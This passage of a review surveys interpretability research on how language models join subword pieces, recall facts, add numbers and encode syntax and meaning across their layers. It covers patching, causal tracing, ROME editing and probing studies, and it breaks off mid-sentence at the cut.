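Models may differ in how much processing the pieces need. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) used 3,432 English words that six models can receive either whole or as two pieces. They ran the two pieces through each model separately and added the resulting vectors. They then fitted one linear map for all words and checked whether each mapped sum was closest to the vector of the correct whole word.

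In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, this worked well even in late layers. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it worked moderately well for the embeddings but rarely after that, unless the model had processed the two pieces together. This fits Busigin and Pinter's account of Llama 2, in which the layers do more than add the pieces. Still, a sum can be closest to the right word without containing everything the model represents about it.

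### Longer words and relays

A word with more pieces takes more layers to join, but not proportionally more. Busigin and Pinter patched the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, using pairs of words that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion". The patch closed 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. When the middle piece of a three-piece word differed instead of the first, layer 3 was enough, so the distance from the differing piece to the end of the word also matters.

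Some of the information passes through the middle pieces. In a successful run, Busigin and Pinter replaced the stream at a middle piece with the stream from the failed run. The token there is the same in both runs, so the two vectors differ only in what attention has already brought from the first piece. Any loss of canonicity at the last piece must therefore come from missing information that attention would have carried there from the middle piece.

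In five-piece words, each middle piece mattered during a window of two or three layers, and the window started about one layer later with each step along the word. Replacing all the middle pieces at layer 2 lowered canonicity by 9 percent in three-piece words and 21 percent in five-piece words. In five-piece words, replacing the middle pieces together lowered canonicity by 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each one alone, so when one piece is replaced, the others can partly make up for it in relaying information. Most of the canonicity remained even when all of them were replaced, so the last piece must also get information about the first piece directly or through relays in other layers.

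Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, saw partial words form before the whole word. They split words into pieces with the model's tokenizer and tried to decode the stream at each piece. For "L|ay|la", the vector at "ay" could be decoded as "Lay" in the first layer, and the vector at "la" as "Layla" in the fifth. They found similar progressive merging in several languages, including Gujarati. The relay experiment makes it plausible that the last piece uses "Lay", though decoding alone does not show this.

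Spelling out a word one character at a time is an extreme version of the same problem. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions spelled out this way. They counted a normal token as recovered if it was among the five best matches for the residual stream at any position. In its best layer, Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96 percent of the tokens, compared with 51 to 55 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and 56 to 71 percent for Llama 3.2 3B.

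Yang and colleagues then blocked attention among the characters of each token. Blocking it in the first five layers reduced recovery in all three models. Accuracy also fell much more when blocking started in an early layer than in a late one. This is independent causal evidence for the attention step, although the mask, as they define it, also stops each character from attending to itself, which may account for some of the effect.

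Recovering more tokens did not always lead to better answers. On one set of science questions, spelling out the words lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and Llama's by 35.8, even though Llama recovered more of the tokens. Llama recovered many of them only in its later layers. When Yang and colleagues removed the recovered tokens' directions from the stream, accuracy fell if they started in early layers and hardly changed if they started in late ones, so tokens recovered late may not help the model answer.

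### Position encoding and depth

Busigin and Pinter found both steps in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys, join word pieces within 1 to 5 layers. Models that add learned absolute positions to the token vectors, as GPT-2 does, take 5 to 10 layers. The table gives the first layer, counted from zero, at which patching the stream at the last piece closed 80 percent of the gap. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens.

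| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, Pythia (three sizes), Llama 2, Gemma 2 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 (two sizes), GPT-Neo, OPT (two sizes) | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

No other property that Busigin and Pinter compared divides the models in this way. GPT-J and GPT-Neo have the same training data, tokenizer and activation function, but GPT-J reaches 80 percent at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5. GPT-J is larger, but size does not explain the pattern, because the smallest model, Pythia 410M, reaches 80 percent by layer 3. The parallel layout of GPT-J and Pythia does not explain it either, because Llama 2 and Gemma 2 are sequential and reach 80 percent just as early.

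Even so, the five models with learned positions come from only three families, and none of the twelve has a counterpart that differs only in position encoding. The obvious test would be to train such a pair.

Busigin and Pinter suggest an explanation that they have not tested. With rotary encoding or ALiBi, the attention score depends directly on the distance between two positions, so an early head can pick out the previous piece in one step. With learned absolute positions, the model first has to compute which positions are adjacent, which may take several layers.

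The first half of this explanation has some support. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) examines heads in Gemma 7B that attend by position alone, including a previous-token head in the first layer. These heads rely on the rotary encoding's fastest rotations, and the paper proves that a model with no position encoding cannot build such heads.

The second half fits less well with Kamoda and colleagues' analysis, which found that GPT-2's learned positions already favour nearby tokens in the first layer. But a general preference for nearby tokens is weaker than picking out exactly the previous one. Kamoda and colleagues also studied the smallest GPT-2, while Busigin and Pinter used two larger versions.

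### Naturally split words and other languages

Canonicity compares a split word with its intact version, so the paired experiment covers only words that also exist as single tokens. This excludes rare words, technical terms and many names, which are the words that models most often have to join. Kaplan and colleagues could not decode 22.6 percent of naturally split words from any layer of Llama 2 7B. Those words may be missing from the model's inner vocabulary, or the model may represent them in a form that the method cannot read. Busigin and Pinter similarly note of their own score that a vector that differs from the intact word's might still work well in later layers.

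Artificial splits are also unusual inputs, because "poor" almost always appears as one token in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that models can handle such splits without having trained on them, but do worse the further a split departs from the normal one. They also found that models treat the text as if it contained misspellings. The paired experiment may therefore partly measure how a model corrects for errors, whereas a naturally split word always comes in the same pieces.

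The patching experiments presented each word alone, after a start token, but the results seem to carry over to ordinary sentences. Busigin and Pinter averaged the layer-2 vectors of successful splits and of failed splits, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. For new words in Wikipedia sentences, a successful split scored higher along this direction than a failed one 91 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. The test left out the middle 60 percent of splits, which made it easier.

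All the words Busigin and Pinter study are English, which tokenizers split into unusually few tokens. Mehta and colleagues report that Qwen3's tokenizer uses about ten times as many tokens for Odia, a language of eastern India, as for English text with the same content, although the number of characters is similar. Hindi takes more than four times as many tokens as English.

Models also tolerate unusual splits better in some languages than in others. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) split the prompts of six benchmarks into tokens at random in 27 languages. Compared with normal tokenization, average scores fell by 24 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11 percent for Qwen3 8B and 10 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces. They left nine languages,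 including Tamil and Bengali, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters.

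## Recalling facts and adding numbers

Joining word pieces gives a model a vector for a whole name, but many prompts also require a fact about it. For example, "Beats Music is owned by" should be completed with "Apple". The prompt doesn't mention Apple, so the answer has to come from the model's weights and reach the final position, three words after the name. The best-known studies of this process used GPT-2 and GPT-J, and work on newer models has confirmed some of their findings and revised others.

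### From "Beats Music" to "Apple" in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add information about the company to the vector at "Music", the last token of the name. Researchers call this subject enrichment.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the final position.
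3. In later layers, attention heads at the final position read the enriched vector and extract "Apple".

The evidence comes from about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). Each model answered all of its prompts correctly.

To find out when information reaches the final position, Geva and colleagues stopped that position from attending to certain words, across several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 percent and had its effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the name, even when the prompt mentions the name first.

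They then examined enrichment by applying the logit lens to the vector at the last token of the name. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Across all names, close to half of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share was 4.1 percent for the average of the name's input embeddings. Zeroing the early MLP updates at the name's last token, ten layers at a time, reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88 percent, while zeroing attention updates reduced it by less than 30 percent. This measure counts associated words, so it does not show that the vector holds a particular fact, such as who owns a company.

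For the third step, Geva and colleagues looked for single updates at the final position that ranked the model's answer first. At least one attention update did so in 68.2 percent of prompts, and at least one MLP update did in 31.3 percent. When the final position could not attend to the name, the figure for attention fell to 30.2 percent. Replacing the name's vectors with versions from early layers reduced extraction by up to half, so the attention heads depend on the earlier enrichment.

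### Extraction heads change what they copy

When attention extracted an answer from a name's vector, such as "Apple" from the vector at "Music", the answer's average rank in that vector was 999.5 out of about 50,000 tokens. After the head applied its output-value map, the answer ranked first, so the head did more than move a token that was already at the top.

Some of this change may be translation. The vector at "Music" could hold "owned by Apple" in a direction that the logit lens does not read, and the head could convert it into the output direction for "Apple". Some heads also seem to store facts. Geva and colleagues used the weights alone to calculate which output tokens each head promotes for each input token. In 30.2 percent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten tokens that some head promoted most for a token in the name. In GPT-2 XL, these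 associations were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequently involved heads held hundreds each. The calculation is approximate because it uses raw embeddings, while heads in the running model read enriched vectors.

In factual recall, these heads therefore turn information about a subject into an answer as well as moving it, so the usual summary that attention moves information is incomplete. Either attention or an MLP can select the answer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs two idealised models that retrieve the right fact. In one, attention averages the subject and relation vectors and an MLP selects the answer. The other has no MLP and uses one attention head per relation, which attends to the subject only if the prompt specifies that relation. The softmax in attention then provides the nonlinearity that the MLP provides in the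 first model.

### Causal tracing and its critics

A year before the three-step account, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where models store facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of the name, which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". The third keeps the noise but restores one internal vector from the normal run, to measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

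The noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of giving the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP updates at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention updates recovered only up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the final position.

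If this is right, changing an MLP's weights should change a fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing), which treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory. The key k\* is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle". The new value v\* is an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris". ROME replaces W with:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

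Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text, which helps keep the edit from changing other facts. In a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time after editing.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that successful edits are weak evidence about where a fact is stored. They used causal tracing on 652 facts in GPT-J. Many seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could change them by editing layer 6. Edits to layer 6 tended to work slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), though they should have worked better if causal tracing found the right place to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised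 this only to 94.8 percent.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME scored above 96 percent in every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. They also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The weak relationship is therefore not just a result of ROME working in almost every layer.

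Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as informative. They think it shows where a vector carries factual information during a run, whereas editing shows where a change can override that information. Tracing also drew attention to the last token of the name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit to one layer might then outweigh the contributions of five or ten others, since all of them add to the same stream.

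### Recall in newer models

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the word "canonical" for the account in which subject information builds up at the last token of the name and attention retrieves the answer. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites in every language model it tested: early attention and MLP blocks at the name, and middle-to-late blocks at the final position. It also examined LLaVA-style models, which feed images into a language model, and found that only the later site was active. The paper hypothesises that these models struggle to recall facts about pictured things because they cannot use the early MLPs.

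The relative importance of early attention and early MLPs in recalling facts may differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models. Early MLPs had the larger effect in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, while early attention did in Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. They infer that Qwen models store facts in attention. However, their tests partly disagreed. Cutting off the attention updates that tracing had picked out hardly reduced the effect, which they attribute to the cutting method. A third test, which zeroed the updates of five layers at a time, again pointed to attention.

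Attention could look important in both tests even if the MLPs held all the facts. Early attention brings the first pieces of a name to its last token, so restoring that attention would give later MLPs a clean version of the name, and zeroing it would leave them with only the last piece.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied enrichment in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each. They copied the name's vectors from one layer into all later layers, so later processing couldn't change them, and looked for the earliest layer they could copy from with the model still answering correctly. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. The requested fact is therefore usually available early, even though words associated with a name kept accumulating into the upper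 layers of GPT-2 XL.

Hochman and colleagues then tested which of these early layers the model needs to recall a fact. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they passed the name only through selected layers and filled in the others from a prompt about Bill Gates. They searched for a sequence of layers that still produced "German". Counting the embedding as a step, the sequences averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. About a third of the sequences in Llama and 79 percent of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

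In more than 80 percent of cases, the search also found a second sequence that led to the same answer. These backup sequences were longer and ended much later, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. The experiment shows that the models can use these sequences, but not that they do in ordinary runs.

These results may explain why tracing and editing disagree. If several layers must process the name before a fact becomes available, editing any one of them can change the answer, even if that layer does not store the whole fact. Hochman and colleagues call the idea that facts are stored in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". However, their method tests whole layers, so it does not show how much attention and MLPs each contribute.

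They also revise the extraction step. In one test, later layers received the finished vector for the right name, but all earlier layers held vectors for the wrong one. Llama then failed on 44.5 percent of prompts and Qwen on 56 percent. For many facts, therefore, a single enriched vector is not enough, and later positions must collect information about the name at several depths.

### Answers that add up from partial clues

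In the three-step account, heads pick out the one fact the prompt asks for. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a less selective process, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. They split each head's direct contribution to the logits according to the words the head attends to.

For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to the name and promote things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to the relation and promote many countries, whatever the subject. A third group does both. The MLPs at the final position also promote countries in general, without favouring the right one. Suppose one head of each of the first two kinds adds the following amounts to three logits:

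| Source | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that reads "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Head that reads "country" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither head can identify the answer alone, but after softmax "Italy" is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as either alternative. Unlike the MLP neuron in the "New York" example, this method needs no threshold, because the token that both clues support ranks highest.

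The name-reading heads can promote answers that are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one head promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues used a small set of handwritten prompts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. They also saw early signs that relation-reading heads depend more on the subject in larger models. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a similar method can work perfectly in a one-layer model without MLPs. In its construction, one head promotes every answer of the right type and another filters out those that do not belong to the subject.

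Chughtai and colleagues suggest this process helps explain the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Training on the first sentence strengthens the enrichment of A and the heads that extract B from it, but neither change helps the model recall A when given B.

An MLP can supply the information about a relation, such as "capital of", as a single vector. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) prompted GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland and applied the logit lens at the final position. "Poland" was the top token in layers 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" became the top token in layer 19, when the MLP added its update. They saved this update and used it in place of the last six MLP updates in runs where the text was only a repeated string of unrelated words, such as "table mug free China".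 The vector promoted "Beijing", even though nothing in the text suggested capitals.

A constant vector can do this if it raises the logits of capitals in general, while the representation of "China" in the residual stream raises the logit of "Beijing" above the others. This would be another case where the model adds up separate clues, and it fits Chughtai and colleagues' finding that the MLPs at the final position promote every answer of the right type.

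The method made the right capital the top token in 21.3 percent of cases. A vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5 percent of cases, and one for forming the past tense in 7.8 percent. In GPT-J, capitalisation worked well but the other two effects were weaker. Merullo and colleagues also tested relations that are not one-to-one and found no sign of the same mechanism.

One experiment compared recall with copying by removing MLPs from the last layers downwards. In one task, the model had to name an object's colour, with an example showing whether to copy "brown" as it appeared or to write "Brown". Removing 24 MLPs from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, reduced accuracy by 17 percent when copying was enough. Accuracy dropped by 73 percent when the model had to capitalise the word, leaving only 1 percent of answers correct. Late MLPs therefore matter much more when the answer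 is not already in the text, although capitalising a word is a very limited form of recall.

### Adding three-digit numbers

An addition prompt contains both numbers but not their sum, so the model has to bring the numbers together and calculate. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) traced this process in the 32-layer Llama 3 8B with prompts such as "Calculate: 123+300 = ". The tokenizer represents every whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so the model produces the entire answer in a single prediction. It was right about 99 percent of the time.

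Yan first copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another with a different sum. The model never answered with the first prompt's sum when the vector was copied at any layer up to 16, and always did from layer 17 onwards. Copying the vectors at all the other positions instead produced the first prompt's sum about 99 percent of the time up to layer 16 and almost never afterwards. The last position has therefore received the information it needs from the rest of the prompt by about layer 17.

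Yan then zeroed every attention update from a chosen layer to the end. Accuracy collapsed when the zeroing started at layer 16 or earlier, but stayed at 99.9 percent or higher when it started just after the boundary. According to the paper's text, starting at layer 17 is harmless, but its table shows a collapse at 17 and full accuracy at 18. The paper numbers layers from one in some places and apparently from zero in others, which may explain the difference. Either way, the second half of the model can finish the sum at the last position without further attention updates.

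These experiments do not show how much of the sum has been computed by the time attention has delivered its information. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) trained probes to read the answer from the last position of the same model. Accuracy first passed 50 percent at layer 19 and peaked at 92 percent at layer 29, which suggests that MLPs do a good part of the calculation after that point. However, the probes had fewer than eight training examples per possible answer, so they may have failed to detect an answer that was already present.

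The way the last position encodes digits also keeps changing in these layers. Yan found directions for individual digits of the sum. Subtracting the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adding the one for 5, for example, can change an answer from 423 to 453. A direction learned from sums in the 400s usually failed on sums with a different hundreds digit. Similarly, when the tens digits differed, the directions for the same total of the two ones digits had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 at layer 17 but only 0.41 at layer 28.

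Yan converted directions from one context to another by rotating them. The rotated directions worked almost as well as those learned in the new context, which is less surprising given that Yan fitted each rotation to those learned directions.

All of this applies to one model and to answers that fit in a single token. If an answer takes several tokens, the model may need attention again to produce the later tokens.

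### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Earlier research that Naganna and colleagues build on describes a model's arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Many MLP neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result, instead of carrying out one algorithm together. If two numbers add up to 423, one neuron might promote results between 400 and 450 and another might promote results that end in 3. As with "Italy", the right answer can score highest because more clues support it than any alternative.

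Naganna and colleagues tested whether models use the same neurons for a plain sum, a word problem and Python code. They ranked the neurons in the later layers of three Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, by their effect on the answer. They did this separately for each format and kept the neurons that appeared in all three rankings.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, they then replaced the activations of all MLP neurons except the shared ones with averages, from layer 16 onwards. Roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to recover almost the full signal for the right answer in addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more. Replacing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed the signal, while replacing equally many random neurons did little. The experiment left attention and the earlier layers intact, so these neurons are sufficient only for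 the last part of the calculation.

The models sometimes solved a problem in one format but not in another. When Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, they repaired more than 97 percent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that most failures come from wrong activations in the shared neurons, not from using different neurons.

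That doesn't explain why the activations were wrong. Activations copied from a successful run already reflect the right numbers, so they could correct the answer even if the original mistake was in the earlier layers or in the attention output.

The shared neurons also do not always respond to the same patterns. On average, only 30.6 percent fell into exactly the same categories in all three formats; the figure was 53.9 percent for addition and 20.1 percent for multiplication. Many others matched in part, since a neuron can belong to several categories. Attention may vary more between formats. Naganna and colleagues cite a 2025 study that identified a small set of attention connections that carry the numbers to the last position in plain sums. Those connections were not enough for word problems or code, where the model must first work out which numbers to use and what to do with them.

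## From word form and syntax to meaning across the layers

In the examples so far, models join word pieces in their early layers and determine a fact or a sum in later ones. Many researchers describe a similar order for language in general, with early layers representing word form and syntax (the grammatical structure of a sentence) and later layers representing more abstract content, such as who did what to whom. The MLP neurons in the Wikipedia model fit this order, responding mostly to shallow patterns in the lower layers and more often to topics in the upper ones.

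The idea that layers progress from word form and syntax to meaning comes largely from 2019 work on BERT, and later research supports only half of it. Meaning becomes easier to decode from the model's representations after the early layers, but syntax usually remains decodable too.

### The order of tasks in BERT

Traditional language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones worked out its meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They trained probes for eight tasks, including these six, illustrated here with the sentence "Ada sold her car":

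| Task | What the probe should find |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | "sold" is a verb |
| Constituents | "her car" is a noun phrase |
| Dependencies | "Ada" is the subject of "sold" |
| Named entities | "Ada" is a person |
| Semantic roles | "her car" is the thing sold |
| Coreference | "her" refers to "Ada" |

They kept BERT's own weights fixed, so the model could not adapt to the tasks. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label. To connect "her" with "Ada", for example, a probe had to rely on the vectors at those two words, because it did not receive the vector at "sold".

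Tenney and colleagues used two measures of where a task belongs. One comes from a probe that reads a weighted sum of all the layers:

h_mix = γ Σ_l s_l h_l

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, and γ sets the overall scale. The weights s_l are learned in training, are positive and sum to 1. The task's "centre of gravity" is the average layer number under these weights, Σ_l l · s_l.

The other measure tracks how the score rises as the probe gets access to more layers. The researchers trained one probe on the embeddings alone, another on the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up to the last layer. If Δ_l is the gain from adding layer l, then:

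expected layer = Σ_l l · Δ_l / Σ_l Δ_l

Suppose a probe scores 70 with the embeddings alone, 78 once layer 1 is added, and 80 once layer 12 is added, and no other layer improves the score. The expected layer is (1 × 8 + 12 × 2)/10 = 3.2.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, part of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues list named entities between dependencies and semantic roles, but their place is less clear because the probe got many of them right after a single layer and kept improving on the rest far into the upper layers. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over nearly the whole network. The 12-layer version showed the same general order.

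The order holds only on average. In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a city. Deeper in the network, they identified it as the thing being "smoked" before changing the label to an organisation, the sports team. In this case, the probes identified the semantic role before the correct type of name, the reverse of the average order.

### Objections to the pipeline

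Coreference often links words that are far apart, whereas a name is usually a few words long. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) show in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* that this difference in distance can change the order of the tasks. They used the 12-layer BERT and seven of the eight tasks, and grouped the examples by how many tokens the relevant words spanned. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and one other task, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer spans.

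Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length range. But dependencies spanning at least nine tokens had a higher expected layer than names spanning three to five. By varying the mix of lengths for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks. Some differences between tasks therefore hold whatever the mix of lengths, but a ranking from one dataset partly reflects how long its examples are.

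Part-of-speech tagging also doesn't happen at a single layer. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim probed a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one trained on 104 languages. They found that the tasks appeared across the layers in roughly the same order as in English. They then examined the 1,720 words that at least one of their part-of-speech probes had mislabelled.

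The probes' overall accuracy peaked in the middle layers, but the pattern differed by word class. For small, fixed classes such as determiners and pronouns, accuracy rose over about the first six layers and then levelled off. Nouns reached high accuracy early, while verbs kept improving for longer. Accuracy for adjectives and adverbs fell in the later layers. In both models, the probes also confused nouns with adjectives much more often in the second half of the network than in the first.

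*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) questions the measures used by Tenney and colleagues. Their expected layers have a correlation of 0.93 with the pipeline order, but their centres of gravity have a correlation of only 0.32, which is not statistically significant. Niu and colleagues argue that the expected layer is misleading because the most semantic tasks do not belong to any particular layer. If a task's score rose by the same amount in each of 24 layers, its expected layer would be 12.5, higher than for a task that gains mainly in the first few layers. A high value can therefore mean that the gains are spread out rather than late. The largest gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them.

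Niu and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2019 study of BERT, in which Jawahar and colleagues placed surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Probes for surface properties, such as sentence length, did peak early, at layers 3 and 4 of 12. The three syntactic tasks peaked at layers 6, 7 and 9. Four of the five semantic tasks peaked in the same range, and the other peaked at layer 12. The peak layer can also depend on a tiny difference in accuracy, such as the 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11 for the tense of the main verb. Niu and colleagues concede that some of these "semantic" tasks are arguably grammatical too, including tense and whether the subject is singular or plural.

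They conclude that the data fit a pipeline no better than an alternative in which BERT holds surface, syntactic and semantic information together throughout its layers. Their criticism leaves intact only the distinction between surface properties and everything else.

Another weakness of all this work is that probes can find information the model does not use, as Tenney and colleagues acknowledged. For example, in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3 models can identify rhetorically parallel phrases in sermons, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". On a scale where 1 means that every true parallel ranks above every other phrase, a probe of the model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.93. When the researchers asked the models in a prompt, the scores were only 0.17 to 0.18.

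The probe may have relied on traces of position in the vectors, since parallel phrases tend to stand close together and a ranking based on distance alone scored 0.98. The prompts presented the candidates in random order, which removed this clue. The results therefore do not establish that the models represent the parallels but cannot identify them when prompted.

McGovern and colleagues also tested whether a probe could match stories that illustrate the same proverb. This task depends on very abstract content, so on the usual account, scores should be higher in later layers. They were between 0.33 and 0.35 in every layer. Because these scores are so low, the lack of a trend may only mean that the probe could extract little of this information from any layer.

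### Syntax and word form in current models

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntactic knowledge in transformers. Of these, 56 used probes and reported where syntactic information was easiest to read, most often in the middle layers rather than the early ones. The reviewers note that most studies describe the middle layers as stronger without claiming that syntax is missing elsewhere. They also note that the boundary between "middle" and "upper" varies between studies.

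The review covers papers up to July 2025, and BERT and its variants account for 58 percent of the results. Only 19 percent of the studies intervened on a model to see what its behaviour depends on. This matters because a probe's success is a poor guide to how well a model uses the information the probe reads. In the reviewed studies, models handle grammatical agreement better than phenomena that involve meaning, such as negation, yet probes succeed about equally often for both.

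In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) extended this kind of work to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and to six languages. They trained probes to recognise a word's lexeme, which "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, such as the past tense that "walked" and "jumped" share.

Linear probes could identify a word's inflection at every layer, with about 90 to 100 percent accuracy in English. Accuracy for the lexeme, the word's identity apart from its inflection, started at 80 to 100 percent and fell with depth. The drop was largest in Turkish, from 95 to 25 percent, and smaller in the larger English models. However, lexemes are harder to predict than inflections because there are far more of them.

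To check whether the probes had memorised their training words, Li and Subramani trained control probes on random labels, one for each word form. For inflection, the real probes were 40 to 60 percentage points more accurate than the controls. For lexemes, there was almost no difference. A probe that recognises each word form can learn either its lexeme or a random label. The early vectors therefore clearly identify the word, but this test provides little evidence that they group "walk" with "walked".

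Li and Subramani also changed the inflection a vector expresses by subtracting the average vector for one form, such as the past tense, and adding the average for another, such as the "-ing" form. In most models this changed the probe's prediction. They judged success by the probe rather than by the text the model then generated, so the experiment shows that inflection has a consistent direction but not that the model relies on it.

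Gerald Penn, who co-authored the 2022 reanalysis criticizing the pipeline, has since co-developed a method that tries to avoid probes altogether. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) compare the directions and lengths of the vectors at all positions in a text. They call a token's vector a magnet if the lengths of the other vectors depend strongly on how closely they point in its direction. The other vectors are short near the direction of a "repelling" magnet and long near that of an "attracting" one.

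In five models, including Llama 3.2 3B, repelling magnets in the early layers were mostly function words such as "the" and "was". The correlation between a token's magnet score and whether it was a function or content word reached 0.8, then declined with depth. The researchers also set the vectors of strong magnets to zero in versions of BERT trained for particular tasks. Removing the early repelling magnets cut part-of-speech tagging accuracy from 91 percent to below 10 percent but reduced accuracy on semantic tasks only slightly. Removing late attracting magnets hurt semantic tasks more than part-of-speech tagging.

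Liu and colleagues regard this as support for early syntax and late semantics, but at least part of it has a simpler explanation. Tagging requires a correct label for every word, so deleting the function words is bound to lower accuracy. Sentiment analysis needs only one label for the whole text, and "the" and "was" are little help in judging whether a film was good. Their comparison with random deletions controls for the number of deleted words but not for their type. A model can also recognise most function words from the token alone, without analysing the sentence.

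### Separating syntax from meaning in DeepSeek-V3

If syntax and meaning are separate parts of a sentence's vector, averaging should be able to isolate them. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tried this with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They started with about 2,000 English sentences and gave each one two partners:
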